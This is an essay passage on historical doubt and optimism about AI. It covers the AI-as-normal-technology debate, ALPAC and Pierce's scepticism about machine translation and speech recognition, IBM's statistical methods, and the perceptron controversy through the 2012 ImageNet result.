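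The comparison with railways makes AI investment look more durable than it is. Victorian track and 1990s fibre stayed useful for decades, so later owners could buy them cheaply and wait for demand to catch up. AI companies spend much of their money on chips that become outdated within a few years. A crash would leave behind buildings, power connections and trained models, but perhaps less of lasting value for each dollar spent than the earlier busts did.

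The investment boom doesn't show that claims about AGI are right, just as a bust wouldn't show that they are wrong. Investors' willingness to commit $895 billion, or to value a company at $1.4 trillion, shows only what they expect. Railway investors were just as confident in 1845, even though, Odlyzko argues, they had reliable figures showing that there wouldn't be enough traffic.

### AI as normal technology

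The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) uses the history of earlier technologies to argue more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and will transform the economy over decades. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, explains the term "general-purpose technology" by contrasting steam power with better bread ovens, which help only bakers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control rather than something like a new species.

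Their argument depends on separating what AI can do from what people do with it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages and gives reasons for delay at each:

- **Methods**, such as large language models. Researchers tend to crowd around a few popular ideas and neglect others.
- **Products**, such as a program that helps people write code. A model that can do a task may not do it reliably enough to sell.
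- **Early adoption** by individuals. People have to learn how to use the product, and in risky work they have to show that it is safe.
- **Adaptation** by society. Companies have to reorganise, and some uses require new laws or customs.

Factories adopted electricity slowly for similar reasons. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, and about half by 1920. Many early adopters just replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor, and gained little. Factories gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work instead of clustering them around a central drive shaft.

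In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that AI is spreading slowly, as new technologies usually do. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

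Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if the models improve quickly, so they found it strange that some readers came round to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. For the same reason, their view wouldn't be confirmed by a stock market crash or refuted by a run of mathematical breakthroughs. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that new technologies normally create bubbles. All this makes the view hard to test in the short run, though Narayanan and Kapoor did make some riskier predictions, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

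### The class in dispute

Critics object that comparing AI with electricity assumes the point in dispute, which is whether AI is a similar kind of technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take time to reshape an economy, but doubts that AI belongs in that category, because earlier tools helped people think or act on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking itself. The essay also warns that anyone who reasons only from past technologies will conclude that no change can be bigger than those already seen.

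The critics face the reference class problem too, because they have pointed out a difference between AI and electricity but still have to show that it would make AI spread faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the group that produced the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI Futures Project, tries to show this. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that AI is easy to adopt because people can talk to it as they would to an assistant. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. These results are too far apart for both to be good measures of how much doctors rely on AI, and neither is recent enough to describe practice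 in late 2026.

The AI Futures Project's main argument depends on AI companies, which are the quickest to adopt their own products, rather than on doctors. If AI speeds up AI research, each model could help to build a better one. The group expects this recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that can overcome many of the obstacles in other fields. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reduces the whole dispute to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities.

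The comparison with electricity is stronger where progress has to wait for experiments or permission than where it has to wait for skilled labour. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so manufacturers had to wait until enough engineers and managers had worked out how to do it. An AI that could do the engineers' and managers' work would remove much of that delay, and the decades that electricity took would be a poor guide. But a drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, and a legislature could still refuse to change a law.

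Narayanan and Kapoor have given more attention to self-improvement over time. In their 2025 guide, they said that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world, but they conceded in a note that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example.

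In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study AI self-improvement and the obstacles to adoption (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep growing quickly, but still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. They also report a first test of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

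That result is compatible with AI already speeding up research that people direct. In the same month, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration, with substantial uncertainty, to AI's help with writing code, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

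## Doubt that proved wrong in machine translation and speech recognition

Doubters' forecasts can also be wrong. In the 1960s John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, cast doubt on machine translation and speech recognition, and much of the American funding for both fields then disappeared. Ordinary phones can now translate languages and recognize speech.

### What ALPAC measured

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded research on machine translation, mostly from Russian into English, for about ten years. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), with Pierce as chairman. Two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), had become disillusioned with it.

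The best evidence in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is an experiment by the psychologist John Carroll, an ALPAC member. He compared six English translations of passages from a Russian book, three by people and three by machines. Eighteen Harvard students who knew no Russian rated 144 sentences each, from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (perfectly clear). The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A rating of 5 meant a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study.

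The committee also printed sample translations of an article on space biology. Russian has one word for both "cell" and "cage" and another for both "tissue" and "fabric", so one program produced "cages of different fabrics". Another translated the Russian name for guinea pigs, which means something like "little sea pigs", as "maritime piglets".

In a separate test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics documents were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When the output was edited by hand, comprehension was still 13% lower, and the editing used up the savings. An Air Force unit that edited machine translations this way spent about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged it $33. A government translation service charged other agencies $16 per 1,000 English words and used fewer than a tenth of its contract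 translators in a typical month.

Hutchins thinks parts of this were unfair. The committee compared the samples with much more readable output from a 1954 demonstration, whose program only had to handle a small set of prepared sentences. Two of the four systems it sampled were still experimental. The committee also considered only the needs of American scientists and officials, and ignored businesses and other countries. Even so, he agrees that the quality was poor and didn't justify the money spent.

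### What ALPAC expected and recommended

ALPAC counted output as machine translation only if it was useful without human editing. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of success by that standard. It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely, but said nobody could rule one out. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who worked on translation at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He thought it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would have the basic knowledge they needed.

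The committee recommended that the government support computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, whether or not it led to practical translation. This research included statistical work and experiments in translation. Pierce later estimated that it would need $2.5 million to $3 million a year, shared among four or five centres. The committee also recommended spending on practical help for human translators, such as better glossaries and faster production. Hutchins presents only the practical list as the committee's final recommendations, but the research recommendation comes first on the same page.

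The committee therefore never called machine translation hopeless, although Hutchins says the public and other scientists took that message from its report. He writes that substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. The committee was only partly responsible, since government agencies had been losing confidence for several years. Georgetown University's project, which the committee criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. A project at the University of Texas continued until 1975.

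The committee was much more accurate about timing than its critics. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, predicted that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years, perhaps sooner. For general text, he was wrong by decades. The successes of the 1970s were narrow ones, such as a Canadian system that from 1977 translated about five million words of weather forecasts a year.

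Lehmann (1989), who had led the Texas project, thought it hard to overstate the damage the committee had done. He pointed out that 22 years later another committee of the same academy named a translating telephone one of six leading challenges in computing, after learning that Japan was spending $120 million to develop one.

### Pierce's letter on speech

In 1952 Bell Labs built a machine that could recognise the digits zero to nine with 90% accuracy, but only when its inventor spoke them, according to the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*. In 1969 Pierce published a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in an acoustics journal. He wrote in the abstract, which IEEE (2021) reproduces, that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away" and that the special-purpose kind is "severely limited".

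Pierce mainly argued that people don't recognise speech by its sounds alone. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises one of his examples, in which a native English speaker on a noisy train can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English can't. Both hear the same sounds, so the native speaker must be filling the gaps from knowledge of the language and of what people are likely to say. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that could type whatever anyone said, was "simply impossible" unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

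Pierce also objected to how researchers worked. Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek*, quotes his complaint that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything definite from it. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," Pierce wrote. (He also accused the field of using glamour to attract money.)

Furui says the judgement behind the letter stopped speech recognition research at Bell Labs, which resumed only some years later under Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese company NTT. Liberman thinks the letter did even more harm than the ALPAC report, because most other American researchers then either kept to very limited problems or stayed out of the field. Even so, in 1971 the US defence research agency began a six-year project on understanding speech, with teams at several universities and companies,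 and IBM started its own research the following year.

### McCarthy's reply

In November 1969 McCarthy drafted an answer to Pierce, taking his points in order.

| Pierce's point | McCarthy's answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers use glamour to get money | Pierce gives no argument, so there is nothing to answer |
| A program that understands nothing can pass for a person | True, some of the time |
| Keyboards and screens are good enough | Most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type |
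| Speech can't be recognised without a native speaker's knowledge | Partly true, with four qualifications |
| The work teaches us nothing about speech | Most researchers are learning about speech, and about programming for very complex conditions |
| The results of experiments are often obscure | True, because computer science is new and has no settled standards for a good experiment |
| 95% accuracy on a few words has no economic use | Not yet, but it may have one with faster machines and better programs |
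| Researchers should ask what they can expect to achieve | These are reasonable questions |

McCarthy agreed that speakers often leave out sounds, and that typing what they said in standard English often requires understanding it. But he gave four reasons why this might not be fatal:

- Nobody yet knew how much speech a machine could transcribe from sound and grammar alone.
- A phonetic record of what someone had actually said might be useful even if it wasn't standard English.
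- A computer taking commands could work out which ones made sense at that moment, as a human listener does.
- Research on meaning was moving even more slowly than research on speech, but programmers could combine the two later.

In 1969 a PDP-10 computer could recognise 100 words with 95% accuracy as fast as people spoke them, which he admitted wasn't good enough. He expected that speech might become economically useful for limited jobs, such as giving commands to a shared computer, if machines became ten times faster, programs improved for a few more years, and a screen showed users what the computer had recognised.

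*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) estimated that computers had become about 100,000 times faster since 1950, which works out at tenfold every eight years. At that rate, McCarthy's faster machines arrived in about 1977. General dictation took much longer and needed a new method, but he hadn't promised it. In his draft, McCarthy was right to treat Pierce's "impossible" as an open question, though he gave little evidence that the answer would be favourable.

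### How IBM recognised speech

Frederick Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM went into speech recognition partly because it worried that customers might one day have all the computing power they needed. Someone suggested that recognising speech would use a lot of it. Jelinek, who took over the speech recognition group in 1972, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels.

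His group imagined that a speaker has a string of words *W* in mind and sends it through a noisy channel, consisting of the speaker's voice, the microphone and the equipment that processes the signal. What comes out is a sound signal *A*. The machine has to find the words that are most probable given that signal. By Bayes' rule:

*P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)*

The signal is the same whichever words the machine considers, so it can ignore *P(A)* and choose the *W* that maximises:

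*P(A|W) × P(W)*

The first factor, the acoustic model, is the probability that these words would produce this signal. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone would say these words at all.

Suppose a machine has recognised "they sell" and is choosing between three endings. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Ending | Probability of the sound, given the words | Probability of the words | Product |
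|---|---|---|---|
| "ice cream" | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| "I scream" | 3 in 100 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 33 billion |
| "old cars" | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 trillion |

"I scream" fits the sound slightly better than "ice cream", but hardly anyone would say "they sell I scream". "Old cars" is an ordinary thing to say but sounds nothing like the recording. The machine picks "ice cream", which beats "I scream" by more than 600,000 to one.

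Estimating the probability of the words was the difficult part. A linguist in the group said, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but never did. The group instead used trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it. To estimate how often "cream" follows "sell ice", a program divides the number of times "sell ice cream" appears in a large collection of text by the number of times "sell ice" appears.

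Many sensible phrases never appear in any given collection of text, and a count of zero would make the machine reject them however clearly someone said them. IBM therefore blended the trigram estimate with estimates for word pairs and single words. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the text doesn't contain "sell ice cream". If "cream" follows "ice" 40% of the time, the blended estimate for "cream" after "sell ice" is still about 12%.

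Pierce was right that a listener has to guess, and the second factor in IBM's formula represents that guess. But a machine could make useful guesses with far less than a native speaker's knowledge. Brown and colleagues showed how much a trigram model captured by shuffling the words in each of 38 short English sentences and having the model put them back in order. It recovered 24 sentences exactly and arranged another eight differently but with the same meaning.

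By 1984 IBM had a system that took dictation in close to real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, 50 times that of the PDP-10 program McCarthy described. Users had to train it on their own voices and pause between words, so it fell well short of Pierce's phonetic typewriter. *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, a 1989 Bell Labs abstract, still called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message.

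The group also answered Pierce's complaint about experiments by running different methods on the same recordings and scoring them automatically. According to Liberman, the defence agency's new speech programme adopted this approach from 1986 and made competing teams take the same tests. Some researchers said it felt like going back to kindergarten. But small improvements could now accumulate, and funders could see steady progress even without a successful product.

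### From speech to translation

In 1987 Jelinek's group applied the formula to translation. They pretended that the author of a French sentence *F* had really been thinking in English, and that the French was a garbled version of an English sentence *E*. The machine then looked for the *E* that maximised:

*P(F|E) × P(E)*

The second factor was again a language model, which the group could estimate from ordinary English text. For the first, they needed a large amount of text in both English and French. Brown and colleagues extracted about three million sentence pairs from the debates of Canada's parliament, which publishes them in both languages.

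Nobody had marked which French word translated which English one, so the program had to work this out. A simplified case with only two pairs, "the dog" with "le chien" and "the cat" with "le chat", shows how:

1. The program starts by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word.
2. Within each pair, it divides the credit for each French word equally between the two English words. "The" collects credit for "le" from both pairs, but for "chien" and "chat" from only one each. Its translation is now "le" with a probability of 50%, and "chien" or "chat" with 25% each.
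3. The program divides the credit again using these new probabilities, and "le" rises to 60%. With more rounds it approaches 100%.

In the real experiment, the program learned from 40,000 pairs of sentences that "the" usually becomes "le" or "la". It also rated "bravo" the most likely translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" in approval and French-speaking members shout "Bravo!"

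The group submitted its first results to a 1988 conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer replied that by 1950 researchers had universally recognised the statistical approach as mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." Jelinek calls this a rejection, but the conference proceedings include a paper by the group, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988).

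The reviewer was right that the idea was old. The mathematician Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation in 1949, and researchers soon dropped it on theoretical grounds. Brown and colleagues thought the real obstacles had been slow computers and a shortage of text that computers could read. If they were right, ALPAC was correct to expect little practical progress soon, but partly for reasons it didn't give. Lehmann's claim about the damage would also be hard to assess, because more money in 1970 would not have supplied the computers and text of 1987.

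The blog Earning My Turns (2008) argues that ALPAC got the future of the field "exactly wrong" by expecting progress to come from detailed theories of language. Pierce and his colleagues knew information theory well, so they were well placed to see the statistical alternative. The criticism is fair as to the committee's emphasis, though the committee did include statistics in the research it wanted funded. Pierce also warned that small experiments had been deceptive, and that researchers would face the real problems only when they worked with large enough grammars, dictionaries and collections of text.

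### Both fields today

For about two decades, engineers improved the statistical methods. Speech recognition began to move to deep neural networks around 2010, and translation followed a few years later. When Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, human judges found about 60% fewer errors on simple sentences in several major language pairs. That year, Microsoft researchers reported that their speech recognition system got about 5.9% of the words wrong in a standard set of recorded phone conversations between strangers, roughly the same rate as professional transcribers.

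Results were worse for speakers and languages that were scarce in the training data. In a 2020 test of five companies' speech systems, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found average error rates of 19% for white Americans and 35% for Black Americans. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers found that their Whisper system's error rate in a language roughly halved with every 16-fold increase in training recordings for that language. Whisper did well in Spanish and English, but its Amharic transcripts were useless. Newer systems have probably narrowed these gaps, but in 2024 Google's service still translated fewer than 250 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

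Ease of use also depends on what people will accept. Mitchell argues in *Whether Something Works* that statistical translation succeeded partly because developers expected users to learn to work with "crummy" output, and because new tests compared machines with other machines instead of with human translators. That objection was reasonable in the 1990s, but it is much weaker now that a reader can understand a machine translation of a news story in a major language without any training, which is what ALPAC meant by useful.

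### Where the doubt went too far

ALPAC was right about the systems it examined, and its forecast was correct for at least the next decade. The mistake came mainly from the funders and scientists who read the report and treated that forecast as a verdict on machine translation as a whole. If they had followed all of the report's advice, they would have kept paying for basic research.

Pierce went further about speech, arguing that because people use a great deal of knowledge to understand one another, a machine would need about as much. He didn't consider that counting words in a large enough collection of text might be a good substitute. Some sceptics today argue that a system can't do something because it lacks an ability that people use, as LeCun does about planning and world models. They also have to show that no substitute will work.

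Pierce may still have been right that the *best* recognition needs something like a native speaker's knowledge. IBM's trigram models used only the previous two words as context, and later systems improved partly by using much more. In 2015, Furui urged researchers to take Pierce's letter seriously again for this reason. But if modern systems do have such knowledge, they learned it from data, so the need for it was never a reason to stop research.

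*A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) makes the best case for Pierce. Kenneth Church had helped bring statistical methods back in the 1990s, but thought his generation had picked the "low hanging fruit" and would soon need the deeper science that Pierce had asked for. He also wrote that neither speech recognition nor translation had yet produced something that almost everyone used almost every day, so a sceptic would find decades of spending hard to justify. He suggested that the field might return to theories of language in the 2010s, but it turned instead to neural networks, which rely even more heavily on data.

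The optimists' dates were no more reliable. Around 1990, after twenty years in the field, Furui told an audience at NTT that speech recognition as good as a person's would take another twenty. In 2015 he wrote that it was still far from that level, and a year later Microsoft's system matched human transcribers on the test Microsoft used. His forecast was six years too early if the standard is recognizing speech on clear phone calls, but it is still unfulfilled if the standard is recognizing speech on Pierce's noisy train.

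These two fields show that a person can be right about every existing system and wrong about what will replace it. In 1969 nobody could have learned from the failures of speech recognition that counting words would work, because nobody had yet tried it with enough text. Because the two fields are hand-picked examples, they can't show how often doubters are wrong.

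## Doubt that proved wrong about neural networks

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, including those that replaced statistical methods in speech recognition and translation. Yet most researchers abandoned neural networks twice, around 1970 and again around 2000. The first time, many of them assumed that a correct proof about the limits of one simple kind of network applied to every kind.

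### Rosenblatt's machine

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and his funder, the US Office of Naval Research, presented the "perceptron" to reporters in Washington. Nobody had built one yet, so an IBM computer simulated it. The simulation classified squares by whether they were on the left or right of a field, and was correct in 97 of 100 trials.

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, collected the press reports and interviewed many of the people involved. *The New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. The newspaper also reported him as saying that later perceptrons would recognise people and, after one more difficult step, translate speech instantly. Rosenblatt later compared the popular press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". But in 1959 he wrote that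 his was the first machine capable of having original ideas, so not all of the excitement came from reporters.

The simulated perceptron had learned to tell left from right, but not what a square was. It compared figures by how much they overlapped in its field of view, so it could not recognize a square in a completely new position. Rosenblatt's team went on to build a machine, the Mark I, which had a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison*.

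In its simplest form, a perceptron takes inputs that are each 0 or 1, multiplies each by an adjustable weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. To train it, someone shows it examples and adjusts the weights and threshold slightly after each mistake. If it wrongly outputs 0, for instance, the weights of the inputs that were 1 go up and the threshold goes down. Rosenblatt showed that *if* some setting of the weights gets every example right, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

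### Four inequalities

For some tasks no such setting exists. The best-known is "exclusive or", where the correct answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the two weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Each possible pair of inputs puts a condition on them:

| First input | Second input | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *t* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* > *t* |
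| 0 | 1 | 1 | *b* > *t* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *a* + *b* ≤ *t* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *a* + *b* > 2*t*. The top condition requires that *t* not be negative, so 2*t* is at least as large as *t*, and *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*. This contradicts the bottom condition. No values of *a*, *b* and *t* meet all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

A perceptron with two inputs can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions. With four inputs it can compute 1,882 of 65,536, or about 3%, and with five about 0.002%.

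A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 if at least one input is on (weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5), and another outputs 1 only if both are on (weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5). A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| Inputs | "Either" unit | "Both" unit | Difference | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
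| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers knew all this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive or as an example in a review of the field. They could choose the weights of a small two-layer network by hand, but had no reliable rule for training a large one. Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed this among fifteen unsolved problems.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

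Minsky had been at school with Rosenblatt and argued with him at conferences for years. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, turned the objections into theorems. They studied machines that first compute many simple features of a picture, then weigh them up as a perceptron does. One theorem concerns whether such a machine can tell that a figure is all in one piece, if each feature covers only a small patch:

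1. Take a long figure that is in two pieces, and that a certain change at its left end would join up. A different change at its right end would also join it up, but making both changes would leave it in two pieces again.
2. To be right about the joined figures, the machine's total must rise above the threshold after either change alone.
3. No feature can see both ends. With both changes made, the total therefore rises by both amounts and is even further above the threshold.
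4. The machine declares the figure to be in one piece, which is wrong.

This is the exclusive-or problem again, in the form of a picture. Basing each feature on more of the picture helps only if some features become very large. On a grid of 100 by 100 points, some would have to depend on many hundreds of points each. An ordinary program can solve the problem by starting at one black point, marking every black point connected to it, and checking whether any are left unmarked.

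These theorems still hold for machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had no theorem for networks with more layers. They wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues to carry over, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. It was a bad forecast, but they presented it as a guess and called testing it an important research problem.

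Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the final structure. He added that people can't see at a glance whether a tangled line is in one piece either. Bernard Widrow, who had led a rival neural network project at Stanford, thought the theorems largely irrelevant because his group had been working with much more complicated networks. But the group had never found a general way to train those networks, which made Minsky and Papert's guess harder to dismiss than their theorems.

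### Whether the book caused the decline

Olazaran's evidence shows that research on neural networks was in trouble years before *Perceptrons*, the book that killed it in the popular story. In 1963 the main anthology of early AI research left neural networks out, and its editors called progress on them "barely discernible". Widrow gave up around 1965. He told Olazaran about trying to train networks with several layers: "We tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." He had more success using the same learning rule in antennas that filtered out jamming. Another group in California moved from neural networks to building the robot Shakey.

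Rosenblatt was also short of money. An official at the Office of Naval Research recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger grants well before the book appeared. The defence research agency ARPA, which had far more to spend, preferred symbolic AI, meaning programs that reason by applying rules to symbols. Minsky and Papert's arguments were also circulating by then, and *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) had set out some of them.

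Olazaran calls Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* the final push against neural networks. His later article, *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996), examines how the field came to believe that the book had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. He argues that this official history grew out of the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters benefited from having no credible rival.

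Olazaran starts from the principle that nobody wins a scientific dispute simply by having the better technical case, so he was bound to emphasise social causes. But Widrow left for a technical reason, which Olazaran reports in full. The dates, which don't depend on his sociology, also suggest that the book confirmed a decline already well under way and made it harder to reverse. It is hard to say how much harder, because Congress soon required military research to show a direct military use, and a colleague blamed that rule for the loss of Rosenblatt's remaining grants.

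Neither Minsky nor Papert was a neutral judge of neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admitted to "some hostility" and to annoyance that neural networks were absorbing money and effort. He also said that people had read *Perceptrons* as proving much more than it did. Minsky boasted in 1981 that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons and that ten years had passed without a significant one. But Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons when he died in 1971, and Teuvo Kohonen, Stephen Grossberg, Kunihiko Fukushima and others worked on neural networks throughout the 1970s, though their work was often closer to brain science than to AI.

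Minsky was both a believer and a doubter. Two years after his confident 1967 forecast, he dismissed the kind of network that today's AI depends on.

### Backpropagation

When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which weights to change. All-or-nothing units make this worse, because a tiny change to a weight usually has no effect on the answer and so gives no hint about which direction is better. The solution was to use units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A program can then work backwards through the network, which is why the method is called backpropagation:

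1. Feed in an example and record what every unit does.
2. Compare the final answer with the correct one.
3. Calculate how a small change in each of the last layer's weights would affect the error.
4. Pass the blame back to the units in the layer before, in proportion to their influence. A unit connected to the output by a weight of 2 gets twice as much blame as a similar one connected by a weight of 1.
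5. Repeat for earlier layers, then move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and go on to the next example.

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made backpropagation famous. According to From Gears to Genius' *Neural Networks Reborn*, Paul Werbos had already described the method in a 1974 Harvard thesis that almost nobody read, and David Parker derived it independently in 1985.

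cybertronai's *XOR* reports that a network with two units in its middle layer learned the exclusive-or function after about 558 passes through the four cases, or 2,232 training steps. Papert gave the same figure in 1988 when he asked whether it was more impressive that the network had learned at all or that it had learned so slowly. A couple of runs out of hundreds got stuck on a wrong solution. Minsky and Papert had suggested that someone might find a "powerful convergence theorem" for networks with many layers, like the one Rosenblatt had for a single layer. Backpropagation usually worked without such a guarantee.

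### The second decline

By the late 1990s, networks designed by LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs were reading more than 10% of the cheques written in the United States. Even so, most machine learning researchers were losing interest in neural networks, for good technical reasons.

Networks with many layers were very slow to train. Ignoring the effect of the weights, each layer of the sigmoid units then in use passed back at most a quarter of the error signal it received. After ten layers, the signal could be a million times weaker, so the earliest layers hardly learned. Training data was also scarce. Caltech 101, a popular collection for testing image recognition in the 2000s, had only about 9,000 pictures, which a network with millions of weights could memorise.

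Meanwhile, support vector machines offered firmer theory. They separate two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. For a given set of examples and settings there is one best solution, which the algorithm is sure to find, and mathematicians could relate the width of the gap to the errors to expect on new examples. These machines also escape the four inequalities by adding combinations of the inputs. With the product of the two inputs as a third input, for example, a single layer can compute exclusive or by checking whether

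*first input + second input − 2 × product > 0.5*

According to Marovi's *ImageNet Classification with Deep CNNs*, many researchers doubted that deep networks could compete with methods that used features carefully designed by experts.

Preferring a method that works better is reasonable, but the preference also affected what researchers could publish. In 2003 Patrice Simard and two colleagues at Microsoft wrote that the organisers of a leading conference had noticed a pattern in the papers submitted in 2000. Having "neural networks" in the title was negatively correlated with acceptance. (The conference was called Neural Information Processing Systems.)

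A few groups carried on, including those of Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Switzerland. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme, led by Hinton, that brought several of these researchers together.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs learned from about 1.2 million of them and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made an error if the right category wasn't among its five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network entry from Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up, which used older methods, had 26.2%.

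*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the system, a network with eight layers of adjustable weights and 60 million parameters that learned by backpropagation. Training it took five to six days on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. Its units passed the error signal back at full strength whenever they were active, which helped keep the signal from fading. Removing any of the middle layers raised the error rate of the network's top guess by about two percentage points, so the extra layers were not sterile.

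In a 2017 reprint of the paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled that a leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most researchers then believed that people had to design such systems by hand. Within two years of the contest, nearly all the leading entrants used deep networks, and in 2015 the winner's error rate was below 4%.

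### How the doubt outgrew the evidence

In 1969, Minsky and Papert proved limits on what single-layer neural networks can compute and guessed that networks with more layers would be limited too. Readers remembered this as a proof about neural networks in general, and the field overcorrected. Papert blamed a habit in AI of looking for one universal mechanism, which led people to judge each approach as a whole instead of asking which tasks it suited. Anyone who cites LeCun's objections to LLMs to show that AI as a whole has failed is making the same mistake.

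The doubt then reduced the evidence that could have corrected it. Suppose a good approach gives each group working on it a 5% chance of a breakthrough within ten years, while a bad approach gives none. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the approach is good, then sees 100 groups fail for ten years, should lower that chance to less than 1%. If only five groups are trying, the same ten years of failure should lower it to 44%. Minsky and Papert thought that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons in the 1960s. Far fewer were trying in the 1970s, so the lack of results in that decade was much weaker evidence against the approach, although students choosing a subject and officials choosing whom to fund probably didn't see it that way.

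### The case for the doubters

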